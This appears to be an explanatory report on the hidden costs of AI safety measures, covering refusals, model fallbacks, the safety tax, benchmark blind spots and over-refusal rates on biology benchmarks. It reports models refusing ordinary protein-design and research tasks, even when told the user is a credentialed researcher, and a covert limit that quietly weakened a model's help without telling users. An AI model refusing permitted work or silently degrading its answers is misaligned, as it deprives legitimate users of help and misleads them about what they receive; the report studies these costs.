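# The Costs of AI Safety Measures on Subtle, Hard-to-Evaluate Tasks

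## What does a safety measure cost, and which tasks are hard to grade?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can help with nearly any task that people can put into words, including dangerous ones. Developers respond with safety measures, which are any changes to a model or the system around it intended to reduce harm from the model's use or behaviour. These measures can also make the model less useful for legitimate tasks, which is called collateral loss.

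Some of this loss is hard to avoid because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A model that refuses to discuss the venom would be little help with this kind of research.

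Developers can add safety measures at several points. The earliest is data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Later, refusal training teaches the model to decline requests judged harmful. Most methods do this with pairs of sensitive prompts and refusals, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025). Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and triggers a block when it flags one. Context gating, a descriptive label rather than a settled technical term, limits the information or tools that reach a model while it works, for instance by withholding a confidential file or switching off web search.

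Refusal training and classifiers both cause errors on individual requests. An over-refusal occurs when a model declines a request it should have answered, and a false positive is a legitimate request that a classifier flags. Anthropic uses "false positive" more narrowly, for flagged requests outside the range the company meant to block. By that definition, a vaccine researcher's virology question is not a false positive if the filter flags it as designed. The researcher still doesn't get an answer, so the wider definition is the relevant one for collateral loss.

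### Four forms of loss

A refusal is the most obvious loss from a safety measure, because the user knows they got no answer. They don't know whether the answer would have been any good.

A fallback is milder than a refusal because the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with broad filters on biology and cybersecurity, and when a filter fires, a model from Anthropic's weaker Opus line answers. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that replied, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Programmers who build on the model through its API, the interface for other software, receive a stop reason and decide whether to tell their own customers. At launch, Anthropic called a fallback "a far better experience than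 an outright refusal" (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). That is probably right for most questions, but users learn from the notice only that a switch took place, and they can't compare the Opus answer with the one Fable 5 would have written.

A safety measure can also make answers worse without the user knowing. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had it weaken its help with cutting-edge AI development without telling users, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic put the affected share at roughly 0.03% of traffic. The company apologised after a day of protest, and the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) records the replacement, a visible fallback to an Opus model.

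Losses can go unnoticed even when no one hides them, though. Refusal training alters the same weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour) that the model's other skills depend on. Data filtering and unlearning may remove harmless knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge. These losses don't trigger a filter, so users get no notice of them, and the developer may not know about them either.

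Part of this silent loss is called the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is the drop in a model's general performance caused by safety training. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, had earlier discussed reducing the "alignment tax" in a broader sense, meaning whatever is lost by insisting on aligned systems. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They ran models with and without a long prompt that showed a polite, helpful assistant at work. With the prompt, small models wrote worse Python code, but the two largest wrote better code.

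Later work made the quantity explicit. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a difference between two scores:

tax = Φ(model before safety training, D) − Φ(model after safety training, D)

Here D is a set of tests and Φ is the model's score on them. If safety training damages a skill that no test in D covers, the measured tax is zero.

The remaining loss comes from users who stop asking. Anthropic's help page on model switching lists Fable 5 as not recommended for professional biology research or drug development. A biologist who follows that advice never sends the question, and neither does a nurse who has gone back to the textbook after three refusals. These users know what they have given up, but the developer can't count it because unsent questions leave no flagged requests in its logs.

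### What makes a task hard to grade

People can notice a loss of quality only if they can tell a good result from a slightly worse one, which is difficult for some kinds of work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has criteria that are harder to specify, and reasonable experts may disagree.

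Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. Not all fuzzy tasks have this problem. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, for example, even if they can't spell out the rule. From here on, this report uses "hard-to-grade task" somewhat more broadly, to mean any task with no quick, agreed check of whether the result is good.

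The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, approaches the matter from the easy end. He lists five properties that make a task easy to check and therefore easy to train a model on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- a checker can handle many solutions at once;
- the check tracks real quality closely;
- solutions fall into a ranking from worse to better, and not only into right and wrong.

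A programming exercise with unit tests meets most of the criteria listed. Unit tests are small programs that run the code and check its output against the expected output. They finish in seconds and leave little room for dispute. If a safety measure made a model worse at such exercises, the pass rate would drop, and any laboratory could see it the same day.

A research hypothesis meets almost none of these conditions. It has no answer key, because nobody yet knows whether it is true. Results also come late. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. Waiting may be the only option. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that even peer review often cannot establish how much a research idea will matter, and that only its effect in the world can.

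Advice to a distressed person is hard to grade for other reasons. Suppose someone writes that their marriage has ended and they have stopped sleeping. Two experienced counsellors may disagree about whether to offer practical steps or ask another question first. The person seldom reports back, and nobody learns how they would have fared with a different reply. A good reply may also differ from a mediocre one only in a single sentence or in tone.

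When quality depends on details, graders can easily miss it even if a standard exists. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office workdays, uses an AI judge with an explicit list of checks. A second model, Astra 6.2, reached the same verdict as the judge on 178 of 180 runs when it used the same list, but agreed on only 70% of its readings without it. The second model could apply the written standard but did not arrive at it unaided. Usually, nobody has written such a list for advice or research ideas.

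The same profession can include both work that is easy to grade and work that is hard to grade. Software engineering is the standard example of checkable work, but *sudo L7* (2026), a set of 60 tasks modelled on a senior engineer's job, has 374 criteria that an attempt must meet to pass, and 203 of them (54%) are not about whether the code works. Most of those 203 cover things like communication, verification and truthful reporting. A model could therefore get worse at judging what to tell a colleague and still pass every unit test.

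Hard-to-grade tasks fall into several kinds, as *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* explains at some length. A reader's comment there separates tasks that are merely expensive to verify from the rest, which is useful for measuring collateral loss. A drug candidate is expensive to test, but the trial eventually gives an answer, so a developer with enough money could find out whether a safety measure had made the model's candidates worse. With advice to a distressed person, spending more would produce more opinions but wouldn't settle whether the advice had become worse.

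### Two claims

People who suspect that safety measures reduce performance more than they appear to are usually making two claims. The first, concentration, is that the collateral loss falls mainly on hard-to-grade tasks. The second, invisibility, is that users or developers don't notice the loss, or that it doesn't show up in the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) both groups rely on.

A drop in quality is hard to notice on tasks where quality is hard to judge. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how this looks to a user: on hard-to-check work, a project often seems to be going well, and the user only later finds out that the AI was much less useful than it had looked. The piece is about the models' general tendency to produce impressive-looking work, not about safety measures, but a user who cannot spot that kind of shortfall is unlikely to spot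 one that a safety measure caused.

Either claim can be true without the other. Fable 5's biology filters concentrate the loss in one kind of work, and Anthropic says so publicly. Since an update in August 2026, most everyday health questions get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. The loss therefore falls on professional research, where results come late and are disputed. The example fits imperfectly because the filters select by topic, so some questions whose answers a chemist could look up surely go to the weaker model along with the open-ended ones.

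The covert limit on AI development shows the reverse. According to the system card, the safeguard targeted work such as pipelines for training models, distributed computing infrastructure and the design of specialised chips. Much of this is engineering, where an engineer can measure whether the code runs and how fast. The engineer could not see that the model had held back a better version, but this was because Anthropic had hidden the limit, not because the work was hard to grade. People discovered the limit by reading a paragraph in a 319-page document.

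To test whether a safety measure's costs are concentrated in hard-to-grade tasks, researchers could run the same model with and without the measure on both easy- and hard-to-grade tasks, and have experts grade the hard ones without knowing which version wrote each answer. The claim would be in doubt if scores on unit-tested code and mathematics fell as far as the experts' grades did. It would also be in doubt if losses depended on subject matter, so that scores fell as much on a toxicology quiz with an answer key as on a toxicology research plan. Suitable pairs of models exist. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with some safeguards lifted to a small number of vetted partners. Giving vetted users a version with looser safeguards is called trusted access.

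A loss of quality from a safety measure would be noticeable if ordinary benchmark scores dropped whenever experts' grades did, or if users shown unlabelled answers produced with and without the measure could reliably pick the weaker one. Askell and colleagues found some early evidence on the second point when they asked crowdworkers to choose between answers from models of different sizes. Preference rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the result to the workers, who had brief instructions and a reason to hurry. If a safety measure had reduced quality by as much as the difference between those two models, the same workers would probably have missed it. Specialists reading answers in their own field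 might do much better, and most people with something to lose on subtle tasks are specialists.

Someone who believes both that the loss is concentrated in hard-to-grade tasks and that benchmarks miss it can explain away any failure to find that concentration. This defense has some force. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four of his five properties, so a flat score on them is weak evidence about research ideas or delicate advice. It is equally weak evidence that a loss exists. If a large blind comparison by experts found no difference, anyone who holds both claims should accept that result as evidence against them.

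## How can a set of benchmarks miss a real loss?

A safety measure can make a model significantly worse at some tasks while barely changing its benchmark scores, so a developer who relies on those scores may underestimate the loss. This can happen for several reasons, some of which apply even when the affected tasks are easy to grade.

### Averaging

Developers often combine many tests into one number. If the tests cover k types of task, the overall loss is

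overall loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

where L is the number of points lost on a type of task and w is the weight of that type, meaning its share of the total. The weights add up to 1.

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 equally weighted questions, 20 of which ask the model to criticise the plan for an experiment. A safety measure lowers the model's score on those 20 by 30 points without affecting the rest. The average falls by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. If the same round of training also raised the other scores by 0.7 points, the average would go up slightly, and the developer would report an improvement.

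Natural-language researchers encountered this problem before chatbots were common. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) proposed counting "negative flips", the share of items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. An average score hides these losses when enough other items go from wrong to right. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) examined successive versions of a model behind OpenAI's API and found that 55% of updates helped some prompts and hurt others on the same task.

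The weights also depend on which tasks the benchmark's designers included, and these may not match what people use the model for. Any type of task they left out has a weight of zero, and hard-to-grade tasks are likely to be left out because they are so expensive to grade. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, leaving out every benchmark that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model. That was sensible for a study of this size, but it excludes most of what a counsellor or a research supervisor would want to test.

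### Questions that are too easy to answer well

A multiple-choice test lists the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. A toxicologist usually needs something harder, such as a warning about a dangerous by-product that nobody has mentioned. A safety measure could make the model less likely to give that warning without affecting its ability to pick the by-product from a list of four.

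Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's format has a large effect on how it ranks models. Across their benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers. This is a good reason not to treat a multiple-choice score as a substitute for a written one, though it doesn't prove that multiple choice hides losses.

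Test questions also tend to be tidier than real ones, which can hide substantial losses. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. Like refusal training, this adjusts a finished model's behaviour, though it is not a safety measure. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

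The researchers then asked the models factual and medical questions in ordinary user messages. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user also mentioned being sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style caused no comparable damage, so the warmth was probably responsible. All these questions had checkable answers, so the study is good evidence that common benchmarks can miss a loss even when it isn't hard to grade. The result is also mildly reassuring, because the researchers found the loss with question sets already in wide use.

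Safety measures are more likely to produce mistakes when a request is neither plainly harmful nor plainly harmless, as when a novelist asks about poison or a nurse asks about overdoses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks defined in advance, 89% used fixed data and 68% relied on single, isolated exchanges. It cites earlier work in which prompts that shared the label "violent wrongdoing" split into practical planning and fictional role-play. A benchmark that treats the two alike cannot show whether a model has learned to tell them apart.

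The review covers tests of harm, not of usefulness, and presents its counts as indicative. It is still relevant to collateral loss, because developers use such tests to decide whether a safety measure worked. Yu and colleagues describe a chain of proxies in which a benchmark reduces "safety" to a set of prompts and then reduces the model's answers to a number, such as a refusal rate. A higher refusal rate may mean that the model recognises danger better, or that it refuses more requests of every kind. Desai and colleagues found that models with better scores on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, so a developer who looks only at the refusal score could mistake a loss for progress.

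### Scores near the ceiling

A model that answers nearly every question on a benchmark correctly can become noticeably weaker and still pass. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and rated 29 of them highly or very highly saturated, meaning they no longer separate the leading models well.

A standard model from educational testing, which Desai and colleagues also used, shows the size of the effect. It gives the chance of a right answer as

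chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose a safety measure lowers the model's ability by one unit on this scale. The model's score drops from 50% to 27% on questions that match its original ability, but only from 98.2% to 95.3% on questions four units easier. The same loss of ability lowers the score by 23 points on the harder test and 3 points on the easier one. Scores vary less by chance near the ceiling, but the easier test would still need almost nine times as many questions as the harder one to detect the change.

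### Too few questions

A benchmark score is an estimate. Another set of equally hard questions would have given a slightly different score, and so might a second run on the same questions. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. When answers are marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, added a component to an existing unlearning method and compared a model unlearned with it to one unlearned without it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, the model without the addition scored 0.4512 (74 problems solved) and the model with it scored 0.4146 (68 solved), a fall of 0.037. Both models had gone through unlearning, so the difference reflects the effect of the addition, not of unlearning itself.

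The fall is only 0.67 standard errors. Researchers usually want about 1.96 before they call a difference significant, which here would have taken a fall of 18 problems. The result is compatible with anything from a true loss of 14 points to a true gain of 7, so HumanEval alone could not have ruled out serious damage. Tang and Khanna looked at 13 scores, eight of which rose, and concluded that the addition had preserved the model's general capability. That is a fair reading of the whole set, especially since the score on a programming benchmark three times larger fell by only 0.006.

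Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose a safety measure truly lowers a score from 45% to 42%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions. If each model gets its own independent sample of questions, marked right or wrong, it works out as

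n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.58) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300 per model

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket is the random variation in the two models' answers, and the 0.03 is the drop to be detected. The required number of problems is about 26 times the number in HumanEval.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed. If each model gets a separate sample, one may happen to get harder questions. A hard question that both models answer tends to lower both scores, so most of that variation disappears when the developer subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question. Suppose the two models' results differ on only 10% of questions, with 6.5% going from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. About 860 questions are then enough to detect the 3-point fall. Miller gets 969 in an example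 with different assumptions.

Pairing the results by problem also shows what the totals hide. If the model lost six problems on HumanEval and gained none, chance would produce a result that lopsided only about 3% of the time. If it lost 13 and gained 7, the same six-problem fall would be consistent with chance. The figure of 0.67 standard errors matches the formula for independent samples, which gives the same result in both cases.

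Averaging shrinks a loss, so detecting it takes more questions. To detect the invented benchmark's 0.6-point fall from an average of 45%, a developer would need about 108,000 questions per model with independent samples. A test of only experiment criticism would need about 40 per model to detect a fall from 75% to 45%. A small test of the right task can therefore detect a loss far more reliably than a much larger general one. But someone first has to suspect that the task is affected and find experts to grade the answers.

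Many published comparisons don't account for statistical uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When researchers do report standard errors, these may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate them by 40 to 60%. Understated errors can make a random fluctuation look like a safety tax, or make a finding of "no change" seem far more certain than it is.

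### Testing the wrong system

Safety classifiers and context gating work outside the model's weights, so a researcher who tests the model alone will not detect any loss they cause. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would get the same score on such a test, even though a virologist using Fable 5 may get an answer from an Opus model instead.

Testing the finished product fixes this only if the questions sometimes trigger the safeguards. A benchmark of algebra and film trivia would show almost nothing about a biology filter. The product may also change between tests. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a company can change a hosted model's weights, filters, tools or rules for routing requests without changing the model's name. A developer who compares scores from March and June may be measuring several changes at once.

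### Judges that cannot tell good from adequate

Developers increasingly use another language model to grade written answers. Ulurmak and Kurban list several known biases in these model judges, including preferences for longer answers, tidy formatting and text that resembles their own. If safety training made a model's answers longer and neater but less useful, such a judge might record an improvement.

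Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, and their automatic judge gave the same rating as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Their ratings differed mainly where the expert had inferred a meaning beyond the explicit wording. The sample is small, but the disagreements matter because good advice in this field differs from adequate advice largely in how well it recognizes unstated meaning.

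A judge like this makes a loss look smaller than it is. Suppose the share of good answers falls from 80% to 50%, and the rest are merely adequate. The judge passes 85% of the good answers but also 65% of the adequate ones. The measured score then falls from 81% to 75%, so a 30-point loss appears as 6 points. The number of questions needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs roughly 25 times as many. A pass mark can hide even more of the loss, because an answer that drops from excellent to acceptable still passes. Among the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on such binary outcomes.

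Fixed formulas can fail in the same way. Tang and Khanna scored unlearning partly by whether the model had stopped giving the answers it was supposed to forget. When they raised the strength of their added component from zero to its default, the overall unlearning score rose from 0.688 to 0.785. But the model's replies to questions on the forgotten material became much more repetitive, and a program that detects gibberish rated them as far less coherent. The metric can miss this damage because a nonsense reply also avoids the forbidden answer, and Tang and Khanna call it "blind to output usability".

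### If benchmarks agree, shouldn't a loss show up somewhere?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is a good reason to take it seriously when a whole set of scores barely changes. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it tracks (1 would mean two benchmarks put the models in the same order). For benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in their scores.

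If a safety measure damaged a general ability, such as following a long argument, many of these scores should fall together. Several small drops in the same direction can be convincing even when none is significant alone. Flat scores on twenty varied, unsaturated benchmarks are therefore good evidence against a broad loss.

The evidence against a narrow loss is much weaker, because these correlations describe differences between models. Newer, larger models usually beat older ones at nearly everything, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. A safety measure could still make a model worse at one kind of task without lowering its other scores.

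Factor analysis, the method behind many of these findings, makes the distinction explicit. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, it separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. In its simplest form,

score on a test = (loading × general ability) + specific part

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on general ability. A broad loss lowers general ability and, with it, every score that depends on it. A narrow loss lowers one specific part and leaves the other tests alone. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a single factor behind 90% of the variation in five benchmarks, yet HumanEval and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04. Some of its correlations rest on as few as five models, so the exact figure deserves little trust.

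How easily a narrow loss can occur depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two possible explanations. Models may have one deep ability that drives all their scores, in which case damaging one skill alone would be hard. Or developers may work on many unrelated skills at once for commercial reasons, so that the scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the second explanation because Claude models formed their own cluster, strong on agentic tasks and weaker on advanced mathematics, but it notes that this pattern is only borderline significant.

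Over-refusal is a clearer case of a loss that is independent of capability scores. Desai and colleagues tested whether OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, behaved more like tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension than like other over-refusal tests, and it did not come close to doing so for any of the three. A model can therefore keep its ranking on the usual capability tests while refusing legitimate requests more often. It is unknown whether the quality of advice or research ideas is equally independent of those tests, and a study without human grading can't settle the question.

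Flat scores limit how large a hidden loss can be, but the limit depends on how much of the test the loss affects. If the true average fell by at most 1 point and no type of task improved, a type with half the weight can have lost at most 2 points, while a type with 2% of the weight could have lost up to 50.

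## What do refusals cost people with legitimate work?

Refusals are the easiest kind of collateral loss to count because each one leaves a record of the question and the refusal. Researchers have counted them in biology, cybersecurity, health and social research. The share of legitimate requests refused ranges from almost none to most, depending on the model. Part of this variation comes from disagreement about which requests a model should answer.

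### Why models refuse harmless requests

The harmful requests in refusal training tend to share topics and words, such as "exploit", "toxin" or "overdose", while most harmless requests in the training data are about other things. A model can therefore do well in training by learning to decline anything with those topics or words, without learning why the requests are harmful. It may then refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process.

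More varied training examples can correct that mistake, since the programmer's question is harmless whoever asks it. They don't help when the same words could come from someone with a good reason to ask or someone who would use the answer to do harm. A nurse and someone planning suicide may both ask what dose of a painkiller is fatal. If 999 of every 1,000 people who send this question have a good reason to ask, a rule that refuses the remaining person also refuses the 999, because the model receives the same text from all of them. The nurse can explain who she is, but anyone can type the same explanation.

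A request can be hard to classify as safe or dangerous and still be easy to grade. When a nurse asks about a fatal dose, the answer is easy to check in reference books, even though the intent behind the question is unclear. Advice on whether to forgive an estranged brother is very hard to grade, but nothing about the request sounds dangerous. If refusals depend on how dangerous a request sounds, they will often block checkable questions like the nurse's and allow the one about the brother.

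*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of over-refusal. It used an automated method to generate 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, including about 1,000 that were difficult even for leading models. It also included 600 toxic prompts so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But because the prompts were generated to provoke refusals, the results don't measure how often a working biologist or security analyst is refused. Several studies from 2026 come closer to measuring that.

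### Three tests in biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the protein changes. In one set, the task is to plan the design of a binder, a protein that attaches tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the first prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second and a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus* in the third. The researchers call these risk levels benign, borderline and dual-use.

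Each of 19 models received all 141 prompts five times. A response counted as a strict refusal if the model declined, deflected or answered a narrower question. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. On the benign prompts alone, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 refused 6% or less.

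Weidener and colleagues argue that the overall refusal rate misranks models, because a model can reach a high rate by refusing everything. They prefer Youden's J, a measure of how well a model tells two groups apart:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones. That gap of 78.7 percentage points was the best result of the 19 models, although Grok ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts and 91.5% of benign ones, a gap of 3.8 points. The gap fell from 67.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.4 for Opus 4.7. Both Opus versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the whole drop comes from extra refusals on benign ones.

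J can also mislead, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success. These prompts keep a legitimate research context, and a protein that binds a bacterial toxin could become an antidote. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts with a harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those, 17% of the dual-use prompts and 3.8% of the benign ones. Its J is only 0.132, but it would be one of the better models for someone developing antitoxins. Its J rose to 0.922 when the researchers replaced the dual-use prompts with the 15 harmful ones.

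Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, handle this problem by giving dual-use research its own category. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts in three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers the most dangerous requests, such as how to get around the screening of DNA orders. Models should refuse these for all general users.
- **Biomedical DURC** (149 prompts) covers "dual-use research of concern", such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse the public but answer verified researchers.
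- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, many of them close to dangerous subjects. Models should always answer.

SecureBio's paper on its own benchmark, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, tested 52 models ten times on each prompt. Refusals on the first two sets of prompts combined ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. The paper calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode" for most generally available models.

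That conclusion depends heavily on how the team defined a correct refusal. If a model refuses a virologist's question about virus engineering, BioTIER counts the refusal as correct unless the developer has verified the virologist. This may be the right policy, but the virologist still doesn't get an answer, and the over-refusal figure doesn't include that loss.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer research tasks, in which a model works as an agent with data files and software tools. It included 61 Routine tasks adapted from published studies. One, which resembles antivenom work, calls for short proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin. Another 46 tasks, called Red-Team, contain a hidden hazard. One calls for a way to produce a protein, and the agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by inspecting the attached sequence.

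The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused legitimate work more often than it refused concealed hazards. A refusal can do more harm here than in a chat, because refusing one step can end the whole task.

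Wintermute and colleagues are more cautious than a reader might infer from the 74% figure. They describe Routine refusals as a measure of strictness, which each developer may set differently, and don't call every one an error. They also point out that academic journals had already published the methods.

| Benchmark | Legitimate requests | Refusals treated as correct | Legitimate requests refused |
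|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | Protein design for human proteins | The same tasks for toxins and the most dangerous pathogens | 0% to 91.5% |
| BioTIER | Harmless questions, many near dangerous subjects | Catastrophic requests and, for the public, dual-use research | Under 2% for most models, up to 23.7% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Tasks adapted from published research | Tasks with a concealed hazard | 7% to 74% |

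These definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Kimi K2.6 refused almost every protein-design prompt in RefusalBench, including those about human proteins. In BioTIER it answered about 98% or more of the harmless questions and refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous ones. GPT-5.5 shows a similar gap between the two benchmarks on harmless requests. BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's prompts call for detailed design plans. The two teams may also have used the models through services with different filters. Until someone runs both sets of prompts through the same service, RefusalBench's highest refusal rates remain somewhat suspect.

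Refusal rates also depend on when a model is tested. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on the two dangerous sets had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. All four models still answered nearly the same share of harmless questions as before. That makes Google's change to Gemini encouraging, although it may have made the model less useful to verified virologists, who ask the kind of question that BioTIER puts in its second set.

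### What triggered the refusals in biology

Many of these refusals came from providers' filters rather than from the models' refusal training. Wintermute and colleagues counted the two separately and found that the filter caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%. The Claude results in RefusalBench probably have a similar cause. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Claude models fell under the same reason, "safety policy", which suggests a few standard templates more than case-by-case judgement. All of Anthropic's recent frontier models have also used classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological requests. Biologists lose the answer either way, but developers who want to reduce these refusals need to know whether to retrain the model or adjust the filter.

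Wintermute and colleagues think the filters respond to surface wording. Their Routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", whereas the Red-Team hazards were in data files. Refusal rates on the two kinds of task also correlated at 0.91 across the 16 combinations, which they took as a sign of a single trigger. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a provider that is stricter about biology in general would refuse more of both kinds, whatever its filter responds to. Stronger evidence is that systems blocked antivenom-style work while letting hidden toxins through.

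The BioTIER questions that Claude models wrongly refused also resembled dangerous ones. They clustered in themes that Marshall and colleagues call "close-to-boundary", which cover harmless, high-level or commonly known information about risky subjects. A model that refuses such a question has misjudged the risk, but the task is often easy to grade because the user could find the answer in a textbook.

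RefusalBench allows a closer look at the kind of task, because it includes the same harmless human proteins in eight types of work. The four Claude models together refused:

- 10.1% of prompts about predicting a protein's structure;
- 25.0% about designing a laboratory protocol;
- 27.0% about writing analysis scripts;
- 33.9% about designing binders;
- 83.6% about designing enzymes;
- 100% about making a protein more stable, although this type has only three prompts in the benign tier.

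Before running the test, Weidener and colleagues ranked the task types by how directly someone could act on the output, and refusals broadly rose with that ranking. Refusals also rose somewhat with how hard the output is to grade. Researchers can compare a predicted structure with a measured one, but they have to make and test a new enzyme to know whether the design works. But the Claude models refused protocol design and scripting about equally often, even though anyone can run a script and inspect the output, while experts can reasonably disagree about a protocol. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of scripting prompts across all risk levels and only 57% of those about structure prediction.

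The borderline proteins fit the concentration claim better. For these proteins, the Claude models refused 35% of scripting prompts and every prompt of the other seven types. Weidener and colleagues can't tell whether Anthropic made this exception for scripting on purpose. The company may consider code about a pathogen less dangerous than a redesigned pathogen protein, in which case the difficulty of grading wouldn't explain the difference.

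Telling Claude who was asking made little difference. In a smaller test with 36 of the prompts, the researchers added an instruction saying that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher with approved work. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. This is reasonable if the developer can't verify the statement, but it means honest researchers can't get an answer by explaining themselves. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Boyle works at American Wetware, one of the two companies behind BioSecBench-Refusal.

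### Cyber defenders who sound like attackers

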